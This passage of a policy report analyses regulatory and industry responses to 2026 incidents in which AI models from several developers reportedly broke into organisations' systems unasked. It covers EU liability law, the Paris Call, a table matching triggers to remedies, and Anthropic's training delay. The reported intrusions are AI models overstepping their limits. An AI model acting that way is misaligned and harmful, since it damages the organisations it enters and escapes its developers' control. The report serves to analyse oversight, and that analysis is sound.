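Even if the Act applies, some of its penalties would be clumsy. Regulators can order a model off the market, but that does little if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a company can also shut down one model and use another. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead restrict a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the problem, which would address the cause of the break-ins more directly.

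Gori raised a related problem with European liability law, which lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. That defence makes sense when a thief steals a machine from a factory. In cases of misalignment, it would excuse developers for almost everything, since they never wanted the behaviour. Courts would have to ask what the developer did to prevent it.

#### Calls to slow down

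The break-ins also started a discussion about the speed of AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety research needed time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said she would bring the leading developers together to discuss how to "pace" the technology.

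That week a Commission spokesperson, asked about Amodei's proposal, said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Safety rules and a limit on speed are different measures, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. But a government that thinks its existing rules are enough has less reason to ask companies for more. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, also thought the legal powers were sufficient and that the AI Office mainly needed money, expertise and political support to use them.

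### Two international declarations

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents.

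The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Each company can decide that outside testing would not be appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google's and Meta's models had entered real organisations' systems that summer. The shared alerts could still be useful, since a warning from one developer may prompt another to search its own records, as OpenAI's July announcement did for Anthropic.

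On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A framework that included the United States and China would go well beyond the Paris Call. But Guterres can only ask governments to negotiate, and Trump had told foreign leaders on 19 November that he opposed robust regulation.

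### Which incidents led to which remedies

The table sorts these steps by the kind of incident that seems to have prompted them. "Neither" marks steps that addressed AI risk in general.

| Step in 2026 | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's cybersecurity action plan, July | Misuse | Network defence; testing |
| Commission's first questions to developers, August | Both | Testing and reporting |
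| Von der Leyen's plan for talks on pacing, September | Misalignment | Limits on development, so far only as a subject for discussion |
| FTC investigation, from September | Misalignment, probably | Liability |
| US "Super Intelligence Force", October | Neither | Consultation |
| Commission's questions on the break-ins and planned investigations, October to December | Misalignment | Reporting; liability |
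| Paris Call, November | Neither | Testing and reporting |
| FBI and British warnings about AI-run attacks, November and December | Misuse | Network defence |
| California's lawsuit, November | Misalignment | Liability |
| GAO's chatbot test, November | Misuse | Testing and reporting |
| UN Secretary-General's call, November | Neither | Independent oversight |
| Anthropic's limits on releasing new models, November | Misuse | Access limits |
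| Anthropic's training delay, November | Neither | Limits on development |

Officials responded to misuse mainly by telling possible victims how to defend themselves. The three legal steps against developers in the table were all responses to break-ins that no one had ordered.

This is a small number of cases. Seven of the government steps have a single trigger, four of them misalignment and three misuse. If the triggers had nothing to do with the remedies, the chance that all three legal steps would fall among the four for misalignment is:

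(4 × 3 × 2) ÷ (7 × 6 × 5) ≈ 11%

The three are also not independent, because they concern many of the same break-ins. Classifying the FTC's investigation as a response to both dangers would weaken the pattern.

A plausible reason officials respond differently to misuse than to a model acting unasked is that the suspects differ. When a person misuses AI, the government's first suspect is that person, who may be abroad or impossible to identify, so the quickest useful thing officials can do is publish advice for defenders. When a model breaks into a company unasked, only the developer can be held responsible, and it has a known address, detailed records and money to pay a fine.

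The Commission suffered an AI-aided attack in October, but the investigations it was preparing in December concerned the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If its attackers used ARTEX, as POLITICO reported, the Commission had no obvious developer to investigate. Governments' choice of legal targets may therefore depend more on whom they can reach than on which danger they fear most.

Some steps don't fit the pattern. GAO's test concerned misuse, but it examined how well developers' safeguards worked and offered no advice to possible victims. In its August questions, the Commission also made developers explain how they monitor misuse. Von der Leyen responded to the break-ins that nobody had ordered by proposing a conversation, which has no more legal force than an FBI warning.

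No government step in the table actually limited the development of AI. The only limit came from a company.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would continue its smaller-scale research in the meantime. It would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

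Amodei's statement is a reason not to count the delay as a response to a warning, but incidents may have contributed indirectly. The summer's break-ins had added to the pressure for a slowdown, and Amodei was carrying out an idea he had argued for in September. Anthropic was also facing questions from the FTC and the Commission, which gave it a reason to look careful, and outsiders can't tell how much each of these motives mattered.

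Misuse affected Anthropic's decision to pause the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the filters that block misuse. The pause goes further than anything the governments in the table required, but Anthropic chose it voluntarily and can also decide when the filters are good enough.

The training delay will probably gain little time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. For a delay of 42 days, that is:

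2 ÷ 42 ≈ 5%

3 ÷ 42 ≈ 7%

The estimate comes from a model, so the exact number is not very reliable. But the gain would be small, because Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks and its competitors have not agreed to wait.
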